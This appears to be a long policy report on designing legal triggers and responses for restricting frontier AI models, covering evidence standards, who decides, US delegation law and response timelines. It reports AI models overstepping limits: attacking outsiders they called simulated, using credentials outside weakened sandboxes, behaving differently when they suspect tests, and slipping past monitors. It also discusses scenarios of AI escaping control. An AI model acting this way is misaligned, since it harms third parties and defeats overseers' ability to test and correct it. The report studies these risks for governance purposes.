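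The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. According to Cyber Daily, it had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so the tasks had no apparent solution. It had not been clear to the institute that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to manipulate people.

Mythos 5 had written that the people it was attacking were simulated. If this was a reasonable mistake, the incident would be weak evidence of misalignment. In August the institute could not say how far the model believed they were simulated. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's statement, which called its evidence "a mixed picture".

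In October the institute's researchers published experiments on the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They started from the summary the model used to keep track of its work just before the attack, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

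After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let it continue its task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but lacked the information about training to confirm this.

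This is fairly good evidence against an innocent mistake. But it took nearly three months to produce, and it depends on the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not be faithful. A law that required proof of what a model believed would be slow to take effect and easy to dispute.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cyber challenge with a defined target but could attack someone other than that target.

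| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
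| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate of misbehaviour can reflect a lack of ability as well as good behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because it found no workable way to, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have done so.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better in these scenarios. They also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. The newer models may be better behaved or may just be better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

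Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. The company put models in a sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened, and recorded whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

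A low overall failure rate can hide frequent misbehavior in the runs where a model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 31 of the other 40. Its overall failure rate is 3.1 percent, but its rate when it suspects nothing is 78 percent. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. The 3.1 and 96 percent figures come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is, or act on that belief. But the low failure rate alone cannot rule this pattern out.

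Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes its targets are fake may attack them more freely than real ones. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of the institute's simulated runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32 percent attack rate may exaggerate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5 had called real people simulated, so a model that attacks only targets it considers fake can still harm someone.

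A law that disregarded any test in which the model voices suspicion that it is being tested would give developers a reason to train models not to voice it, and the suspicion itself might remain. Anthropic already found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, expects such awareness to become harder to detect as more capable models get better at concealing it.

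### Three draft triggers

A legislature could base a trigger on an incident, on a failure rate or on missing evidence of safety. An incident trigger might read:

> A model meets the trigger if it attacks, or tries to attack, a person or computer system that nobody authorised it to target. The trigger applies in testing and in ordinary use, whether or not the model treated its target as real.

This clause would have covered both July incidents, including the British one, because it counts failed attempts. It does not mention the model's beliefs or motives, so investigators would only have to establish what the model did and what its task allowed.

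A developer could still object to a restriction. OpenAI's defence would be weak. It describes the main model behind the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype that it did not intend to release, but the prototype harmed an outsider without being released. Anthropic would have a better argument about the British incident, because a government body gave the model internet access, set the faulty tasks and left out the safeguards. A restriction on Mythos 5 would then depend partly on that body's mistakes.

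This difficulty is sharper in four earlier incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that its released models have extra safeguards. Under the draft clause, the parties could argue about whether the testers had authorised the targets by mistake. The clause would be fairer if a developer could rebut the trigger by showing that a person had given the model the wrong target.

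An incident trigger also works only if somebody finds the incident. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A law would have to require such searches, or the companies that searched most thoroughly would face the most restrictions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst ones. The law would also need a minimum level of severity, because METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies, and a law triggered by any of them would apply to almost every company at once.

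A failure-rate trigger might read:

> A model meets the trigger if it takes a prohibited action in at least 5 percent of runs of the designated test.

In the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have met this threshold. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5 would have met it, but Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would not. With a 3 percent threshold, all three would have. The results don't show which threshold is right. Opus 5.5 failed 3.3 percent of Anthropic's scenarios and none of the institute's, so the choice of test matters as much as the threshold.

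Anthropic could object that it had weakened the sandbox on purpose, and OpenAI could point to GPT-6 Astra's remarks about fabricated results. A regulator would object that a model might pass because it recognised the test. Failures are also hard to count. When UK AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating, it treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some cases. The true rate could therefore be above the threshold even if the measured rate were 4.9 percent.

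An incident trigger acts late, and a failure-rate trigger depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. A third version makes uncertainty itself the trigger:

> A developer may not release a model, or run it with internet access, until an independent body finds strong evidence that the model is highly unlikely to cause serious unintended harm.

The table applies the three drafts to the evidence.

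| Case | Incident | Failure rate of 5% | No proof of safety | What the developer could contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Fires | Fires only if someone had tested the model and it had failed | Fires, because the rule covers internal use | The main model was a prototype, and many tasks were impossible |
| Mythos 5 in the British incident | Fires | Fires on the later study's 60% | Unclear, because earlier tests were favourable | The institute's set-up, and whether the model thought its target was real |
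| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox | Does not fire | Fires at 39% | Probably fires | The sandbox was deliberately weak |
| Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's sandbox | Does not fire | Does not fire at 3.1% | Depends on the standard of proof | Whether a low failure rate is enough |
| Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in 96% of cases | Does not fire | Does not fire | Probably fires, because good results carry less weight | Suspicion is not misbehaviour |

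A trigger that requires evidence of both misalignment and dangerous capability could address some of these weaknesses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries about a group of agents that is equally misaligned but more capable, and thinks such a group might take over computers across the internet within six to 12 months. A law aimed at that danger could impose its strictest measures only on a model that both passes a demanding cyber test and often attacks outsiders in simulations. GPT-6 Astra would have met both conditions, since it also broke into the institute's hardest test network. OpenAI could still argue that the model had recognised the simulations as fake.

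### Has the evidence already appeared?

Some advocates of a pause think that evidence of misalignment that should trigger one has already appeared. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would act as though they had set their conditions several years ago. Somebody writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people, act against its developers' intentions or pretend to share their aims. AI systems have since done these things or come close. The advocates conclude that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary precautions and the companies have adopted them. In their view, a model need not have strictly met the old condition, because a pause should cover models that look potentially dangerous as well as those that definitely are.

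The 2020 condition is imaginary, and hindsight makes it easy to choose one that events have since met. It also doesn't account for severity, so it would treat Bing Chat's threats to users in 2023 much like a break-in at a company. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone significantly. Researchers, he says, could have learned little from them about controlling stronger systems. He runs a company that a pause would have held back, and governments could have used the time to build testing bodies and write laws. But he is probably right that alignment researchers have much more to learn from current models.

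The early condition was therefore poorly suited to most of what happened before 2026, though that is harder to say of the attack on Hugging Face. Someone carefully drafting a trigger in 2020 might have required a capable agent, a real victim, a breach of instructions and signs that the agent knew its actions were not allowed. The attack met all four requirements, but no general pause followed.

There were narrower responses. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most testing around the start of October after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did poorly in alignment tests. Amodei, who had thought a pause pointless in 2023, cited the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting slower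 progress. But developers released more capable models that autumn.

People seem to have become more tolerant of such behaviour as it has grown familiar. But governments never set a threshold, so nobody can prove that they relaxed it. The retroactive argument is therefore more useful as a reason to write down a precise condition now than as proof that somebody has broken a promise. A legislature could still restrict future training because of an attack in July 2026, without punishing anyone retroactively or waiting for another attack.

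### Reversing the burden of proof

*Taking control* objects to waiting for evidence of danger. It argues that company safety policies presume a model is safe until auditors show otherwise, while other high-risk industries expect companies to provide affirmative evidence of safety. It also points out that testers can't check for every dangerous behaviour without an exhaustive list of what to look for, which nobody has. Under its proposal, companies training models above a certain amount of compute would have to show that the risk was acceptably low before going ahead.

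This reverses the usual if-then design, because the restriction applies from the start and evidence lifts it. Unlike the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose, it would in principle allow a developer to earn permission.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, and evidence about misalignment usually is. Suppose that withholding a model for six months would cost $10 billion in lost benefits, and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Even a small chance of disaster justifies the wait if researchers can use the six months to find and correct dangerous tendencies, but if they learn nothing, the delay may only postpone the same risk.

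The lost benefits could be large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A national rule would also not bind foreign rivals.

A greater difficulty is that developers may all be unable to meet a strict standard. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Good test results don't provide that guarantee. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But UK AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's methods might not catch this.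 If a regulator required proof that a model would not behave this way, the rule would amount to a ban of unknown length. A regulator with a looser standard might have approved Mythos 5 because of its favourable pre-release results.

The rule's effect also depends on whether it applies to training, internal use or release. A rule that covered only release would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running the main model internally. If the rule barred training, the developer would have no finished model to test, so it would have to draw its evidence from smaller models, its training methods and its security. A legislature could instead require separate permission for each stage, and ask for stronger evidence each time.

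Under Amodei's milder plan, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which would let them examine the training process as well as the finished model. They could then investigate how a bad tendency arose, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded. To make the plan binding, a legislature would have to bar the next step until the evaluators gave their confirmation.

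Developers might also find it easier to prove that a model is contained than that it is well behaved. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Containment has weaknesses too, especially when it relies on a second AI model to monitor the first. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. But outsiders can inspect parts of a containment system without judging a model's motives. For example, before the ExploitGym runs began, an inspector could have tested whether agents in separate environments could pass messages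 through the shared internal system.

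## Who decides that a trigger has been met, and can the response come in time?

An inspector's finding that a company's containment has a gap has no legal effect until the trigger authority accepts it. A legislature could give that role to the developer, an outside evaluator that the developer pays, evaluators who work inside the company, a government agency, a court or an international panel. The people with the best access to the evidence tend to have the most to lose if the trigger is met.

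| Trigger authority | Access to evidence | Likely speed | Expertise | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Hours | Knows its own models best | Loses money, and perhaps its lead, if the trigger fires |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the law or contract allows | Days to weeks | High, but few such organisations exist | Wants the developer to hire it again |
| Evaluators inside the company | Nearly complete, including unreleased models | Hours to days | High, and grows with time on site | May grow close to the staff |
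| Agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Days to months | Uneven, but has intelligence on attackers | Faces political pressure in both directions |
| Court | Whatever the parties present | Days for an emergency order, months for a full case | Little technical knowledge | Has no stake, but waits for someone to sue |
| International panel | Whatever member states allow | Probably months | Can recruit from many countries | Members may protect their own companies |

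California's SB 53 relies on what developers know. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable way to gather information but would be a poor way to trigger a costly restriction, because companies set quite different thresholds and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

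Evaluators paid by the companies they assess have an incentive to go easy on them. An agency could weaken that incentive by assigning evaluators to companies and paying them from a levy on all developers, but some evaluators would still hope for a job at a company they assess. The field is small, and of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

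Evaluators could also work inside the company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider this for certain AI companies, and compares it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of resident inspectors at power plants. Such evaluators would see models that a company uses only internally. They would also already know its systems when something went wrong, whereas the METR and Redwood investigators had six days to learn what had happened at OpenAI. A law could require them to rotate between companies so that they did not become too friendly with the staff.

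A willing agency can act fast. The Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But the department had no published trigger to apply, so nobody could check whether the evidence justified the order. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours.

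A court would be harder to pressure, but it would depend on the agency and the developer to explain the evidence. An international panel might be more acceptable to foreign governments than an American official. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities for a global halt. The United States and China could each veto a Security Council finding against their own companies.

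Dividing the job among several of these bodies seems better than giving it all to one. Evaluators inside the company could make the initial finding, which would immediately start a mild response, such as a short delay in release. An agency would then have to confirm or reject the finding by a deadline, and a court could review the agency's decision.

The law must also say what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stays available until the Secretary of Commerce acts. If the evaluators' finding stood until the agency rejected it, the developer would have a reason to help the agency decide quickly.

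### What American law allows

Congress may pass a law that takes effect when an official finds that a specified event has happened, though it may not give away its power to make laws. The Tariff Act of 1890, for example, let sugar, coffee, tea and a few other goods into the United States free of duty. If the President was satisfied that a country exporting them imposed unfair duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties listed in the Act would then apply.

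Importers argued that this made the President a legislator. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Field v. Clark* (1892) because Congress had already decided what would happen and the President only had to declare that the triggering event had occurred. The response in this if-then law was fixed and compulsory, but the President still had to judge which foreign duties were "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", so a President who disliked the response could have avoided it by finding that none were.

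In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that left more to the President. Congress had told him to adjust import duties to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. After the Tariff Commission had investigated and heard from interested parties, Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer challenged the increase. The Court held that Congress may let an executive official decide when a law takes effect. It may also let officials work out how to apply the law, as long as it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under an AI law, a technical body could likewise run the tests and hear from the developer before a senior official decides whether the trigger has been met.

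This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In that case, the Court kept the test by six votes to three. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services with mandatory contributions from telecommunications companies. Congress had set no maximum contribution, but the Court found that the law gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a clear enough policy and clear enough limits.

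Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future* explains that Congress must still give more guidance when it confers more power. Courts also presume that Congress has not authorised rules of great economic or political importance unless it clearly says so. An agency that halted a major model under a general instruction to "keep AI safe" could therefore easily lose in court. Its case would be much stronger if the law named the trigger and listed the permitted responses. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress also could not assign an executive finding of this kind to an official whom it can itself remove.

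The FCC case also affects what private evaluators may do. A private company prepares the financial projections from which the FCC calculates contributions. The Court approved this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. In 1936, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. A panel of AI companies with the power to halt a rival's model would face the same objection. It is less clear whether an independent evaluator could order a halt on its own, because the Court has not settled whether the Constitution contains a general ban on delegating power to private bodies. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that it does.

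An AI law could get around the problem by adapting the FCC's procedure. If the FCC doesn't change the contribution rate within 14 days of publishing it, the rate counts as approved under FCC rules. The AI law could treat an evaluator's finding as the agency's own unless the agency rejected it within 14 days. An official who wanted to ignore the finding would then have to reject it openly. The arrangement would probably survive a legal challenge only if the agency had real control over its evaluators, as the FCC has over its company.

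#### Who interprets the trigger

For 40 years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court (2024) ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may consider the agency's view. They are still supposed to defer to an agency's findings of fact when the evidence supports them.

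This makes a precise trigger more valuable to an agency. A model meets the draft cyber trigger if it takes control of a test network in at least six of 12 attempts. If the agency counted six successes, a court would probably accept that finding of fact. But the judge would decide afresh whether a run that broke down halfway counts as an "attempt", because that depends on what the law means.

The vaguer draft covers any model that could "significantly help" with a serious cyberattack, and disputes would often be over what those words mean. A vague trigger may therefore leave more decisions to judges rather than to the agency. Congress can avoid some of this by expressly authorizing the agency to define particular terms, which *Loper Bright* permits. Anthropic's draft bill instead rules out deference to the agency, even on questions of fact.

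#### How the European Commission can move a threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the trigger, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and add benchmarks and other indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. Unlike officials under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can both raise and lower the threshold.

The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change within three months, or within six if either extends the period. The US Congress could not copy this check exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber cannot overrule an executive decision alone. Three months is acceptable for a routine update but too long for a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually.

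### From a test result to an enforced response

Suppose a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability to break into computer networks. The table gives two possible timelines. The three days for the evaluator's report come from actual proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. The other numbers are invented.

| Step | Fast route: order first, court later | Slow route: court first, developer contests each step |
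|---|---|---|
| Evaluator confirms the result | 2 days | 30 days |
| Evaluator reports to the agency | 3 days | 3 days |
| Agency reviews the evidence | 2 days | 30 days |
| Court decides | After the order takes effect | 45 days |
| Developer complies | 1 day | 14 days |
| **Total** | **8 days** | **122 days** |

A court can act quickly in an emergency, but an agency can take longer. A developer that hasn't released a model can comply with a ban on release without taking any action, but once people have downloaded the model's weights, no order can recover those copies.

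One measure of the time available to respond is how soon anyone can download a model similar to the one that met the trigger. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

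If these gaps persist, a restriction that takes 122 days would start about a month after a downloadable model matched the restricted one in general ability. In cybersecurity, it would start two or three months before a downloadable model caught up. The fast route would give hospitals, banks and software companies nearly all of the six or seven months to fix weaknesses. A developer that tests its model before release gains extra time, because both estimates compare public models. But these are overall gaps, and an open model might catch up sooner in the skill that worried the legislature.

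Other dangers leave less time than either route needs. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents two days after they got into its servers. Even an eight-day procedure is too slow to stop an attack like that. The company's own monitoring has to cut the agents off automatically, so a law would have to require such a system before any incident.

### Could the decisive evidence come too late?

People who fear human extinction from AI have the strongest reason to object to waiting for a trigger. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers catastrophe likely if AI development continues on its present course. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI activity worldwide. They acknowledge that false alarms could be costly, but argue that if governments use the switch too late,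 "humanity loses". On this view, lawmakers can't rely on fixing the law after a missed trigger, because nobody may be left to amend it.

The objection becomes stronger if AI speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider whether recursive self-improvement could cause an "intelligence explosion" that packs years of progress into months or less. Each generation of AI would speed up work on the next, but new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

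The balance between these forces depends on the returns to research effort, r. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, within about 18 months of full automation AI would be advancing ten times as fast, enough to make a year of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

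At that speed, the 122-day route would allow more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace before the restriction took effect. Even the eight-day route would allow almost three months' worth. By then, newer models might have surpassed the one the evaluators tested at the start.

These figures depend on limited historical data. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the process, and so could research tasks that AI still does badly. Large training runs can take three months or more, which might give an agency time to step in between generations of models. But companies can also improve a finished model without repeating the whole run. Chan and colleagues regard an intelligence explosion as possible rather than certain, but even the possibility makes a slow trigger a serious risk.

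Officials might also never see the evidence. Companies first use the relevant systems internally, and Chan and colleagues found that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies must measure. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will understand it well enough to notice a problem. A misaligned system might also tamper with the development of its successors, and evaluators could then be relying on records it had altered.

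People may disagree about whether a trigger has been met even when they can all see the evidence. Barnett and Scher observe that a warning can convince some people while others find it not at all compelling. If the trigger authority must wait for experts to agree, a halt could come only after the danger is obvious to all of them.

### Earlier triggers and graded responses

The simplest way to leave time for a response is to set the trigger further below the dangerous level. The gap needed depends on how quickly the measured quantity is rising and how long the response takes.

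Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic measure that could serve as an example. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, an average of five percentage points a month. Suppose a legislature wanted protections in place before that share reached 50 percent:

| Growth in the share | Latest safe trigger, 8-day response | Latest safe trigger, 122-day response |
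|---|---|---|
| 5 points a month | About 49% | About 30% |
| 10 points a month | About 47% | About 10% |

With the slow response and the faster growth, the law would have needed to take effect at about 10 percent, which Anthropic had passed by August. With the fast response, the legislature could wait until nearly 50 percent at either growth rate. A fast response therefore lets a government set a later trigger and tolerate more uncertainty about the pace of progress. The 50 percent figure is arbitrary, and all these triggers would be too late if growth accelerated instead of following a straight line.

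An early trigger should start with a response that places little burden on the company. At a low level of automation, a law might only require the company to report the figures each month and let evaluators work on site. At a higher level, it could require the company to run its research agents on isolated networks and show that it can monitor them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. A legislature could reserve that limit, or a halt, for the highest level.

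Barnett and Scher also envisage several levels for their Off Switch, which could differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. A threat from criminals might call for restricting access to a model, while a threat from the model itself might require the company to stop running it. One of their suggested thresholds is whether the world could still carry out a halt if the model's weights became public. Its advantage over a threshold based on expected damage is that it depends on whether officials could still correct a mistake. But to test this, officials would need to know how well the Off Switch worked, and nobody has built it.

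Graded responses answer the objection only if each level is strong enough for the danger at that point. A monthly report would do little about an AI system that was already escaping its developer's control. Someone who thinks today's models might escape control would reasonably want the stricter measures now.

### Are governments ready to respond?

A halt that has been written down but not prepared for will take longer than eight days. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the servers down. Barnett and Scher's open questions include whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what law.

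*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha and colleagues, proposes a way to find such gaps before an emergency. It starts with varied scenarios in four areas: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. For each scenario, raters consider actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model already in use. They judge whether the action would help, whether officials could take it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well the action would work and what side effects it would have.

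In a pilot, the researchers found that in most cases governments could respond in time only if they had prepared. Existing institutions seemed more useful against biological attacks and cyberattacks than against a loss of control or a seizure of power. This is plausible, since countries already have public health agencies and cyber defence teams, but few have an office whose job is to shut down an AI system.

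The loss-of-control scenarios also left the least room for failure. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get all 12 right only about 28 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of getting all 12 right, it would need about a 98 percent chance on each.

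In this small pilot, the researchers identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. They treat the results as illustrations. The rankings could easily change with more raters, but agencies would still need to prepare in advance, because an agency cannot hire experts, negotiate access to data centres and rehearse a shutdown in the week it needs to order one.

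Ordinary planning may miss these needs. The British government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. But officials already assess what the country could do in other emergencies, and in 2026 they reviewed 23 national response capabilities.

Chan and colleagues add that governments could arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs. This would be far less disruptive than switching off a whole data centre, which may also be running hospital software or a bank's website. It would require technical work beforehand so that operators can tell which jobs to stop.

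Legislatures also need to act before an emergency. In September 2026, after a series of grim warnings from AI industry leaders, most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the November election, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). An if-then law can take effect while the legislature is away, but only if legislators have already passed it and funded the people who would carry it out.

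### Responses that depend on other countries

A national law can stop a company within its borders, but some responses achieve little if developers elsewhere carry on.

| Response | What happens if other countries do not follow |
|---|---|
| Stronger security for model weights | Still makes theft harder, including by foreign governments |
| Reports and resident evaluators | Still reveal problems at domestic companies, but not at foreign ones |
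| Help for defenders | Still works, and becomes more important |
| Delay in releasing a model | Buys time until a foreign model catches up |
| Ban on publishing weights | Largely fails once a foreign company publishes a comparable model |
| Long halt in training | Prevents accidents at domestic companies, but foreign ones may take the lead |

The problem is clearest with downloadable models. Raschka calculated that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. An American ban on publishing weights would not have applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger model.

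A halt in training has a similar weakness. US House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026 because he expected the United States to lose its edge over China. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that if one laboratory paused alone, another would become the front-runner, and the world would be no closer to deciding what to do. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition is convenient for a company that wants to keep competing, but a halt by one developer would do nothing about a dangerous model at another.

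Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, which makes verification difficult, and a country that secretly continued training could gain a large lead. Anthropic notes that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. Barnett and Scher think a halt must eventually be global and last for years, but suggest a domestic Off Switch could be a first version. It would let a government test its chain of command and its ability to monitor data centres before a treaty depended on them.

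A law could start security and reporting measures as soon as the trigger was met, and make a long halt in training depend on comparable action abroad. That would answer Johnson's concern, but it would let any rival government prevent the halt by refusing to join it. The legislature would need a separate rule for a model that is out of control, requiring the domestic developer to stop regardless of what anyone else does.

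## What did AI companies do when they reached their own thresholds?

No government has yet had to order such a stop, but AI companies have tried similar rules on themselves. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company frameworks usually include a promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the right protections are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reached thresholds in their frameworks. Each company wrote its own rule, decided whether its model met the condition, and could change the rule at any time.

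### Anthropic's weapons threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It required the company to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3 if a model could substantially help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The original policy also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

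Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model met the condition. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply, at a reasonable cost. Some other companies then adopted similar classifiers. This is good evidence that a threshold can make a company build safeguards, although the account is Anthropic's own, and the company might have built the classifiers anyway to avoid a scandal.

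That month Anthropic also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously the footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and most of the standard stayed the same. But an employee with access is one of the more obvious ways for a model's weights to leak, and the change made the standard easier to meet just as it was about to apply.

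Anthropic keeps a public log of the policy's versions. Up to May 2026, some changes made the policy stricter and others made it looser.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy, with a commitment to pause | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Interval between tests rises from three months to six | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the AI research threshold in two | Stricter |
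| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
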